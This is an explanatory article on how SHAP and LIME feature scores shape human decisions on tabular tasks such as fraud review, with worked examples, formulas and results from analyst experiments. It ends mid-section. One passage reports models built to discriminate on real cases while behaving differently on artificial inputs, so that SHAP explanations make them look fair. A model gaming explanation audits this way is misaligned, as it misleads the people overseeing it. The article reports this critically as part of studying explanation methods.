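# How SHAP and LIME feature scores affect human decisions on tabular data

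## The decision, the conditions compared and the measures used

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model, such as one about a card payment or a loan applicant. Both give each feature of the case a number, called a feature attribution or feature score, which is positive if the feature pushed the model's output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Researchers introduced LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. Developers often show the scores to the person deciding the case, hoping that seeing what moved the prediction will help that person judge when to follow it.

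Tabular data are well suited to testing that hope because each score attaches to a named column that a person can read, such as age, prior convictions or transaction amount. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on people deciding with a model's help. The same few tabular tasks recur: predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years, whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year or what a property will sell for, and deciding whether to approve a loan.

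### One payment, three conditions

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online merchant screens payments. A model gives every transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves transactions that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those that score above 617 (3.2%). Most of the rest go to a human analyst.

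The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the IP address, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. This is enough information to approve the payment, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague. A second condition adds the model's score, such as 580. A third also lists, under the transaction details, the six features that moved the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. Other displays show the feature scores as bars, where the length of a bar shows the size of the feature's score and its colour or direction shows the sign.

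Experiments use these layers of information as separate conditions. In the data-only condition, the person sees only the case. In the model-only condition, they also see the model's prediction or score. In the explanation condition, they see the case, the prediction and an explanation of the prediction.

To measure what an explanation adds, a study must compare decisions made with the prediction and explanation against decisions made with the prediction alone. If people do better with both than with neither, the prediction alone may account for the improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists tried to predict low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a model and SHAP scores than on their own, but none of them saw the model without the scores, so the result is not evidence that the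 scores helped.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this mistake can be. The experiment used visual puzzles, which are not tabular but need the same design. The 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation (a heatmap or a written rationale). They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation. Comparing only the first and last answers would show a gain of almost twelve points, none of which came from the explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale stayed flat after the prediction (3.66, then 3.61) and rose after the explanation (3.81). One weakness of this staged design is that people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to revise their answer again.

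Any list of six coloured items might affect people's decisions, by slowing them down or by making the model look thorough. A difference between the explanation and model-only conditions therefore wouldn't by itself show that the explanation's content mattered, so Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo conditions. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed features with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

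Feature scores would not help a perfectly rational decision-maker, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The software computes the scores from the case and the model, so someone who had already drawn every correct inference from the case and the prediction would learn nothing more from them. Real analysts overlook columns and don't know how the model behaves across thousands of other payments. The scores give them no new facts about the payment, so any help has to come through attention and reasoning. For example, the scores might send analysts back to a detail they missed or reveal that a prediction rests on an implausible reason.

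### Agreement, reliance and accuracy

"Agreement" has two meanings in this literature. Agreement with the model is the share of final decisions that match the prediction, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Agreement between reviewers is how often different people make the same decision on the same case. For example, two analysts who each reject the model's prediction in 20% of cases both agree with the model 80% of the time. They agree with each other every time if they reject the same cases, but only 60% of the time if they reject entirely different ones. To measure agreement between reviewers, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three fraud analysts a shared set of transactions, about 12.5% of each sample, and computed Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

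Agreement with the model includes following both correct and wrong predictions. Over-reliance means following a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, measures how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice. Many studies report less than this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, of which 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. A fall in over-reliance proves little by itself, because a person who rejected every prediction would show no over-reliance.

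Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how these quantities fit together for yes/no decisions. Let $m$ be the model's accuracy, $a_c$ the rate at which people accept its correct predictions, and $a_w$ the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = m\,a_c + (1-m)(1-a_w)$$

$$\text{agreement with the model} = m\,a_c + (1-m)\,a_w$$

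The first term is the same in both lines, but the second counts different responses to wrong predictions. Accepting a wrong prediction adds to agreement, while rejecting one adds to accuracy, because rejecting a wrong answer in a yes/no task means choosing the right one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model is right in 75% of cases. Without an explanation people accept 80% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones; with an explanation they accept 86% and 68%. Over 400 cases, of which the model gets 300 right, that comes to:

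| | Model-only | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (of 300) | 240 | 258 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 100) | 50 | 68 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 100) | 50 | 32 |
| Agreement with the model | 290 (72.5%) | 326 (81.5%) |
| Correct final decisions | 290 (72.5%) | 290 (72.5%) |

Agreement rises by nine points but accuracy stays the same, because the explanation led people to accept 18 correct predictions and 18 wrong ones that they would otherwise have rejected.

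Subtracting the accuracy before from the accuracy after gives the general condition. More acceptance raises accuracy exactly when

$$m\,\Delta a_c > (1-m)\,\Delta a_w$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change in each rate. In the example both sides equal 0.045. Keep the people exactly as they are and swap the model, and the verdict on the explanation changes. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same shift in behaviour raises accuracy by 3.6 points. With one that is right 60% of the time, it lowers accuracy by 3.6 points.

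Suppose people become more likely to accept correct and wrong predictions alike, so that $a_c$ and $a_w$ rise by the same amount $\Delta$. Accuracy then changes by $(2m-1)\Delta$, which is positive for any model that is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the corresponding result that, for people who cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones, expected accuracy rises linearly as they accept more.

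The effect is largest when the model is much better than the person. Suppose that in 100 cases a person alone would get 60 right and the model gets 90 right, with independent mistakes. They disagree on 42 cases, and the model is right in 36 of these. If the person accepts the model's answer in a random half of the disagreements, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. With a model that gets only 62 right, doing the same adds only one percentage point. So in an experiment that pairs untrained participants with a strong model, any display that makes people accept the model's answer more often will tend to raise accuracy, whatever the display contains.

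Complementary performance is a stricter test, which requires the person and model together to do better than either alone. To beat the model, the person must fix more of its errors than they introduce. In the table above, they fix 32 and introduce 42, so the pair's accuracy is 72.5%, below the model's 75%. Schoeffer and colleagues also derive a minimum level of agreement, $2m-1$ for a model with accuracy $m$. Someone who follows a 90%-accurate model in fewer than 80% of cases cannot beat it, however well they choose which predictions to reject. In small samples, a person can also beat the model by luck. If seven of ten predictions are correct, someone who accepts seven at random will beat the model 18.3% of the time.

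The same accuracy can therefore result from opposite kinds of behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a case in which two explanations each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, with a model that is right 70% of the time. With the first explanation, people follow the model in 30% of cases and catch all of its mistakes. With the second, they follow it in 90% of cases and catch none.

The terms over-reliance and under-reliance can also mislead. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and people accept 90% of its correct predictions and 80% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 76%, so they would have done better to accept every prediction, which suggests under-reliance. Yet two thirds of their errors come from accepting wrong predictions, which is over-reliance by definition. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in the published literature. They propose counting reliance only in cases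 where the person and the model differ, and judging it excessive or deficient by comparison with what an ideal decision-maker would do given the same information. The case-by-case definitions are still the usual ones and work as counts of errors, but they are poor guides to whether people should follow the model more or less.

### Discrimination and the decision threshold

Discrimination is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments, or correct and wrong predictions. A person might be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. Researchers usually measure discrimination with signal detection theory, which separates it from the person's readiness to say "yes".

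The analyst's suspicion of a payment can be modelled as a number that varies around one average for legitimate payments and a higher average for fraudulent ones, with the same spread for both. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision threshold is the level of suspicion above which the analyst declines the payment. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but sensitivity and the threshold can both be calculated from the hit rate $H$ (the share of fraudulent payments declined) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (the share of legitimate payments declined).

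$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The number $c$ gives the position of the threshold. It is high for a person who declines only when very suspicious, and low or negative for one who declines readily.

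An analyst who catches 50% of frauds and wrongly declines 16% of legitimate payments has a d′ of about 1, and so does one who catches 69% and wrongly declines 31%. They are equally good at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones, but the second declines payments more readily. Their accuracy can still differ, depending on how common fraud is. If 15% of the payments are fraudulent, which was the actual rate among the reviewed payments that Amarasinghe and colleagues used, the first analyst is right 79% of the time and the second 69%. If half the payments are fraudulent, the first is right 67% of the time and the second 69%.

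The threshold of suspicion for declining a transaction should be higher when fraud is rarer and when wrongly declining a customer costs more relative to missing a fraud. A display that shifts the threshold may therefore help one business and harm another without making analysts any better at distinguishing fraud from legitimate transactions.

The same arithmetic applies to the model's predictions if accepting one counts as "yes", with $a_c$ as the hit rate and $a_w$ as the false-alarm rate. In the worked example, d′ falls from 0.84 to 0.61 and $c$ falls from −0.42 to −0.77. People therefore became worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones and more willing to accept both. Accuracy stayed the same because the model was right three times in four, so the two changes cancelled out.

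Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction in terms of payoff. They take the share of disagreements in which a person sided with the model and ask how well an ideal chooser would have done by siding with it equally often. The difference between this chooser's payoff and the person's is discrimination loss, which comes from siding with the model in the wrong cases. Reliance loss is the further payoff an ideal chooser could gain if free to side with the model more or less often.

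Estimates of d′ are unreliable when each person sees few cases. Participants in such experiments may face only four or five wrong predictions, and many will accept all of them, which gives a rate of 1 and an infinite value of $\Phi^{-1}$. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. Four acceptances out of four then become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. It also advises estimating sensitivity across several test items, because a single item rarely contains enough errors.

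### Deciding once or twice

In a one-step workflow, people see the case and the model's advice together and decide once. In a two-step workflow, they see the case and give an answer, then see the advice and can change their answer. Most recent studies of reliance use a two-step design. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design and 4 used a one-step design, with some using both.

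The two-step design helps researchers separate the model's influence from coincidental agreement. Suppose an analyst thinks a payment is legitimate, the model wrongly classifies it as legitimate too, and the analyst approves it. Under the simple definition this is over-reliance, even though the analyst would have made the same mistake without seeing the model's advice. If researchers record the first answer, they can count only cases where it differed from the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes in those cases: a person who was right may keep their answer or switch to the model's wrong one, and a person who was wrong may keep their answer or switch to the model's correct one. When the first answer already matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance.

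Even when a study records participants' answers before they see the model's advice, it still needs a model-only condition, in which people see the prediction without an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 online participants to predict from tabular records whether university students would drop out. Participants were right in 65.5% of their first choices and 72.3% of their final ones, with a model that was right about 73% of the time. That gain combines results from people who saw feature scores in various formats with results from 72 people who saw only the prediction, so it reflects the effect of the advice as a whole, and no part of it can be attributed to the scores.

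Two-step designs can also change the decisions they measure, because people may anchor on the answer they have just given. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions have no unaided first stage. For example, the flagged payment reached the analyst because of its score, and in ordinary work the analyst sees that score from the start.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Much research on explanations doesn't involve anyone making a decision. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided evaluations into three kinds, and most later authors use this division. In functionally grounded evaluation, a researcher computes a formal property of the explanation, such as how closely it tracks the model, without human participants. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. In application-grounded evaluation, people who normally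 do the job perform it or a close approximation of it.

A common human-grounded task is forward simulation, in which participants see a case and an explanation and guess what the model will predict, whether or not that prediction is correct. This tests how well they understand the model, which is a different skill from making good decisions. A person might learn to predict a model's mistakes without recognising them as mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which performance on such a simulation task did not predict how well explanations helped people with the actual decision.

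Lay participants who judge a defendant's risk of rearrest from a short profile are also doing a human-grounded task, because the question is real but no court would ask them to answer it. The professional analysts reviewing the kind of payments their employer handles are the application-grounded case. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that this label means little unless a study has four things: the real task with measures that reflect its actual goals, real data, real users, and a comparison that can isolate the effect of the explanation. Plain accuracy often doesn't reflect those goals, since it counts missing a fraudulent laptop purchase the same as wrongly declining a purchase of socks.

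More realistic studies tend to have fewer participants. The 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis had about 309 participants on average, and 20 of those studies used novices. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, too few to assign different people to different conditions. They randomised the transactions instead and ran the data-only condition first, then model-only, then the explanations. Each analyst had therefore had more practice by the time the feature scores appeared, so the effect of the scores is mixed with the effect of practice.

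## How LIME and SHAP assign scores to features

LIME and SHAP both alter a case, run the model on the altered versions and turn the differences in output into a score for each feature. For example, an invented fraud model uses two warning signs: a device the customer has never used before and a billing address that doesn't match the card. The model gives a payment with both signs a fraud probability of 0.70.

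| Device | Address | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| known | matches | 0.10 |
| new | matches | 0.30 |
| known | mismatched | 0.20 |
| new | mismatched | 0.70 |

A new device alone adds 0.20 and a mismatched address alone adds 0.10, but the two together add 0.60. The extra 0.30 is an interaction, which appears only when both signs are present. Any method that gives one number per feature has to allocate that 0.30, and LIME and SHAP allocate it differently.

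### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. LIME generates many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and reports the coefficients as the feature scores.

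Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th altered copy, $f(x_i)$ the model's output for it and $\pi_i$ its weight. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the copy keeps the original value of feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\Big(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues limit it to $K$ features. They choose these with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. They then refit the linear model using only those $K$ features.

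The example has only four possible versions of the payment. Suppose the actual payment gets a weight of 1, the two versions with one sign get 0.5 each, and the version with neither gets 0.1. The best-fitting line is then

$$-0.10 + 0.44 \times \text{new device} + 0.34 \times \text{mismatched address}$$

The line gives 0.68 for the actual payment, close to the model's 0.70. For a payment with neither a new device nor a mismatched address, it gives −0.10, which is impossible as a probability and far from the model's 0.10, but that row has so little weight that the error barely affects the fit. A new device raises the model's output by 0.50 when the address is mismatched but by only 0.20 when it matches. LIME's score of 0.44 for the new device is closer to 0.50 because the rows nearest the actual payment count most.

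*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) details the steps that the standard software adds for tabular data. The software divides each numerical column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from that bin. It counts a feature as unchanged if the new value falls in the same bin as the original. The score therefore applies to a range, such as "amount between 40 and 95", rather than to the exact amount. Two payments that share every bin get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, but payments of 94 and 96 can get quite different ones.

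The neighbourhood is also larger than the word "local" suggests. By default, LIME gives a copy that falls in a different bin from the case on $k$ of the $d$ columns a weight of $\exp(-k/1.5d)$. A copy that differs on every column still has a weight of 0.51, about half that of an exact match. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the samples as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, and says that only the weighting makes the fit local.

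With two yes/no features, LIME could query every version of the payment and produce the same scores each time. With dozens of columns, it has to sample copies, 5,000 by default, and each run draws new ones, so the scores can change. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 copies and listing five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs.

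Lasso increases the variation between LIME's runs because, when two features are almost tied, a slightly different sample can decide which one enters the list. Fixing the random seed makes the software produce the same list every time, but another seed might have produced a different one. Drawing more altered copies of the row reduces the variation, and Zhou and colleagues' version of LIME keeps drawing them until the leading feature is reliably ahead of the second.

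### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the formula for SHAP from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley had proposed it in 1953 to divide a payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

The method needs a value function, $v(S)$, which gives the output when only the features in the set $S$ are available. For now, a missing feature means "no warning sign", so the four values of $v$ are the four outputs in the table. The method starts with no features, reveals them one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes to the output. If the device comes first, it gets 0.20 and the address gets 0.40. If the address comes first, it gets 0.10 and the device gets 0.50. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over both orders, which is 0.35 for the device and 0.25 for the address.

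With $M$ features in a full set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

The base value, which is the output with no features available, and the feature scores add up to the prediction, here 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.70. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, for a given value function, Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property, are zero for missing features, and never fall for a feature when the model changes to depend more heavily on it. The proof doesn't show which value function to use or whether the scores help anyone make decisions.

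LIME's scores don't add up in this way, because 0.10 + 0.44 + 0.34 is 0.88. The two methods treat the interaction of 0.30 differently. SHAP gives half of it to each feature, so the device gets 0.20 + 0.15 and the address gets 0.10 + 0.15. The LIME fit adds 0.24 to each feature, which counts most of the interaction twice, and offsets this by lowering the line's starting point from 0.10 to −0.10.

Neither method's scores show the interaction. A second model that outputs 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.70 for the same four rows has no interaction, but its Shapley scores are also 0.35 and 0.25. An analyst can't tell from these scores whether a new device on its own would produce a probability of 0.30 or 0.45.

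*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposes a remedy, SHAP interaction values, which would be 0.20 for the device, 0.10 for the address and 0.30 for the pair. But a model with 111 columns has 6,105 pairs, far too many to show on an analyst's screen.

The same paper reports a small test of whether people find an equal split natural. The 34 online participants saw a decision tree in which a fever and a cough together raised a patient's disease risk from 20 to 80, and were asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. Because the participants could see the tree, the test doesn't show whether someone given only two scores of 30 would realise that the risk depended on having both symptoms.

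### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter

The Shapley formula needs the value of every subset of features, and 111 columns have about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ subsets. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcut, KernelSHAP, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model to them, much as LIME does but with the weights

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

For a model with four features, each subset of one or three features has weight 1/4, and each subset of two has weight 1/8. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the linear model must match the original model exactly on both.

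In the fraud example, the line must therefore give 0.10 for a payment with neither sign and 0.70 for one with both. It is too high for the two rows in between, giving 0.45 instead of 0.30 for the device alone and 0.35 instead of 0.20 for the address alone. Its coefficients are the Shapley values, 0.35 for the device and 0.25 for the address. The earlier LIME fit did not have to match the model at the far end. With many features, KernelSHAP has to sample, so its scores can also vary from run to run.

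TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but works only for models built from decision trees. When a tree splits on a feature missing from the subset, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. Doing this separately for every subset would take too long, so TreeSHAP makes one pass through each tree and tracks the share of subsets that reaches each leaf. For $M$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this reduces the running time from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

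Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) stress in *Explainable AI for Trees* that TreeSHAP's results are exact and do not vary between runs. "Exact" means only that TreeSHAP evaluates the formula without sampling error.

TreeInterpreter, a simpler tool for tree models, follows the case down each tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature used at that split. This amounts to the Shapley procedure with only one order, that of the tree's splits. Suppose equal numbers of training payments fall in the four rows, so the average output is 0.325. If the tree splits on the device first, the average rises to 0.50 and then to 0.70, which gives the device 0.175 and the address 0.20. If it splits on the address first, the address gets 0.125 and the device 0.25. TreeInterpreter therefore ranks the features in opposite orders for the two trees, even though their predictions are identical.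 TreeSHAP gives the device 0.2125 and the address 0.1625 for both trees.

### What "absent" means

These last scores are smaller than 0.35 and 0.25 because the base value has changed from 0.10 to 0.325. A missing feature now means an average over payments with and without the warning sign, rather than "no warning sign". A model usually needs a value in every column, so the software has to fill in the missing ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three main ways to do this. A fixed baseline takes the missing values from one reference case. The marginal method draws them from the whole dataset, ignoring the features that are present. The conditional method draws them only from cases that share the values of the features that are present.

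Suppose 10% of past payments had both signs, 10% had only a new device, 10% had only a mismatched address and 70% had neither. To find the value of knowing only that the device is new, the marginal method fills in a mismatched address 20% of the time, its rate among all payments, and gets 0.38. The conditional method fills it in 50% of the time, its rate among payments from new devices, and gets 0.50. Carrying this through the Shapley formula gives:

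| Way of filling in | Base value | New device | Mismatched address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (neither sign) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.19 | 0.295 | 0.215 |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The scores in every row add up to 0.70. The marginal and conditional scores would be the same if the two signs were independent. Here each sign makes the other more likely, so the conditional method counts part of each sign's effect in the other's score, which narrows the gap between the two signs' scores.

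The marginal and conditional methods differ more sharply in an example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). The model's output is its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second input always equals the first, but the model ignores it. When both are 1, the marginal method gives the first input 0.5 and the second 0. The conditional method gives each of them 0.25, so half the credit goes to an input with no effect on the output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal method is the right one, because it measures what happens when someone changes the model's inputs.

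*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the marginal and conditional methods should depend on the application. The marginal method seems better for an analyst checking whether a prediction rests on an implausible reason, because an analyst using conditional scores could end up investigating a column the model never used.

The marginal method also has a serious weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as an account opened today with 200 past orders. The model has learned nothing about such cases, but its outputs for them still affect the scores. The paper cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against a protected group on real cases but behaved differently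 on artificial ones, so that KernelSHAP's scores made them look fair. LIME has the same weakness because its tabular version samples each column independently.

Kumar and colleagues also show that redundant columns distort conditional scores. Suppose the fraud table gains a second device column that always matches the first. Each copy now scores 0.145, while the address score drops only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.22. The mismatched address now ranks first, although the model's output for every real payment is unchanged.

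Displays labeled "SHAP" may use different methods. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but KernelSHAP approximates them with marginal ones. TreeSHAP originally used the proportion of training cases in each branch, and its developers later added a marginal option. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions on people and lists further possibilities, including drawing the missing values only from cases with particular model outputs.

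### What the scores leave out

Feature scores don't directly show whether a prediction is correct. Suppose a thief and an honest customer buying a gift both use a new phone and a mismatched address. The model gives both payments 0.70, with 0.35 for the device and 0.25 for the address. The scores add up the same way in both cases, even though the prediction is wrong for the honest customer. They could still help an analyst who has outside knowledge, for example that the customer has just moved house, which makes the mismatched address less suspicious. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

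The scores also do not show what causes the outcome. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma, probably because these patients received treatment fastest. A feature score showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would describe that model accurately, but a doctor who took it to mean that asthma protects patients would be making a dangerous mistake. Janzing and colleagues similarly distinguish between the model's output, which the inputs cause, and the real-world outcome, which may have other causes.

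Subtracting a feature's score from the model's output also does not always give the output without that feature. Suppose the merchant sends payments above 0.40 to an analyst. Subtracting the address's 0.25 from 0.70 leaves 0.45, so the payment would seem to need review even if the address matched. The model's actual output with a matching address is 0.30, which is below the threshold. The results differ because the score is an average over different orders, and correcting the address on this payment is only one of the changes in that average.

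Even the sign of a score can mislead someone who wants to change the model's output. Kumar and colleagues give a model with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, whose average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, which is 2 above the average, so the input's score is +2. Someone who wants a higher output might therefore raise $x$, but 2 is the maximum, so any change to $x$ lowers the output. Counterfactual explanations show more directly how to change a prediction, by finding a changed case that gets a different one.

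### From scores to a display

Jesus and colleagues listed only the six of a fraud model's 111 features with the largest absolute scores. They also replaced column names with plain descriptions and converted awkward units to clearer ones, such as seconds to days.

When the list is cut to six features, the visible scores no longer add up to the prediction, and many small hidden scores can together outweigh the few large ones shown. The cut also turns small differences between methods into different lists. In Jesus and colleagues' experiment, the lists from SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features on average, or about three out of six. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features across all the transactions, and its most common feature appeared in 89.7% of them, so analysts saw much the same reasons repeatedly. TreeInterpreter used 107 features, and its most common one appeared in 45.3%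 of transactions.

When a list of features is cut short, sorting by the absolute size of the scores keeps strong evidence on both sides, while sorting from most positive to most negative could remove every reason to think a payment legitimate. In a list that uses colour without bars or numbers, a score of 0.01 looks as alarming as one of 0.35.

Colour also depends on the base value. If the base value is the average output over all payments, it will usually be well below the scores of the payments that reach an analyst. The feature scores for those payments must then add up to a positive number, so their displays will lean towards red whether or not the payments are fraudulent.

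The wording of an explanation can blur the difference between the model and the payment. "High risk: new device" reads as a finding about the customer, when the calculation shows only that a new device raised the model's score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' interface shows the model's score and its percentile alongside a bar chart and written reasons derived from the feature scores. They kept the layout the same for every version of SHAP so that screen design would not cause differences in analysts' decisions. Jesus and colleagues did the same when comparing LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

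## Speed and correctness among professional fraud analysts

The three analysts who saw these lists of six coloured features took part in two experiments, both using payments from the same online merchant. Jesus and colleagues published the first in 2021. Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team that included four people from the first study, repeated it with a changed design, releasing a preprint in 2022 and the final version in 2024. Adding the model's score lowered the analysts' accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Feature scores did not significantly improve accuracy over the model's score alone in either experiment.

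### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues drew 1,300 payments from November 2019, all with the mid-range scores that the merchant sends to human reviewers. They resampled the payments so that about half were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts normally see. The analysts could approve or decline each payment but not escalate it. They reviewed 200 payments with the case data alone, then 200 with the model's score added, then 300 with each of the three kinds of feature scores.

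| Condition | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Mean time | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Model-only | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

When analysts saw only the model's score, they spent about 15 seconds less on each payment, but their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to roughly 50%. Adding feature scores raised their accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points, but it remained lower than when they had no help.

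Jesus and colleagues used a 10% significance level, which is looser than the usual 5%. At that level, the accuracy analysts lost when they saw the model's score was significant (p = 0.08), but the accuracy they regained with feature scores was not. The team had chosen the sample size for the third stage to detect differences of 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five to nine points.

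Part of the 11-point drop in accuracy comes from a higher share of fraud in the model-only condition. The published percentages are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 payments in the data-only condition and 104 among 196 in the model-only condition. The analysts approved at least three quarters of the payments in both conditions, so they made more mistakes where there was more fraud. Reweighting both conditions to half fraud gives accuracies of 60.1% with data only and 52.7% with the model only, a drop of about seven points. Accuracy with SHAP is 59.5% after the same reweighting, about the same as with the case data alone.

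Kappa, which measures agreement between reviewers, fell from 0.41 with data alone to −0.02 with the model's score, but this drop reflects only four or five fewer unanimous verdicts. All three reviewers judged the same payments in only about 25 cases per condition. With three people and two options, a payment gets either a unanimous verdict or a two-to-one split, in which only one of the three pairs agrees. Average pairwise agreement was 76.7% with data alone and 63.3% with the model's score, so about 65% and 45% of verdicts, respectively, were unanimous.

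Kappa can be near zero even when people agree 63% of the time. The analysts called about 77% of payments legitimate, and two people who did that at random would agree on $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or 65%, of them. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the small shared set and the high share of approvals explain the low kappa. Higher agreement also did not mean higher accuracy. The analysts agreed with each other most when they saw LIME's lists (84.6% of the time) and least of the three explanation conditions when they saw SHAP's (64.1%), but they were slightly more accurate with SHAP.

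### Putting a price on mistakes

Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted a test closer to the analysts' ordinary work. They kept fraud at 15%, its actual rate in the reviewed payments, and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague. They also used 500 payments in every condition and added two placebo conditions. Their main outcome was Percent Dollar Regret instead of accuracy. Percent Dollar Regret is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions.

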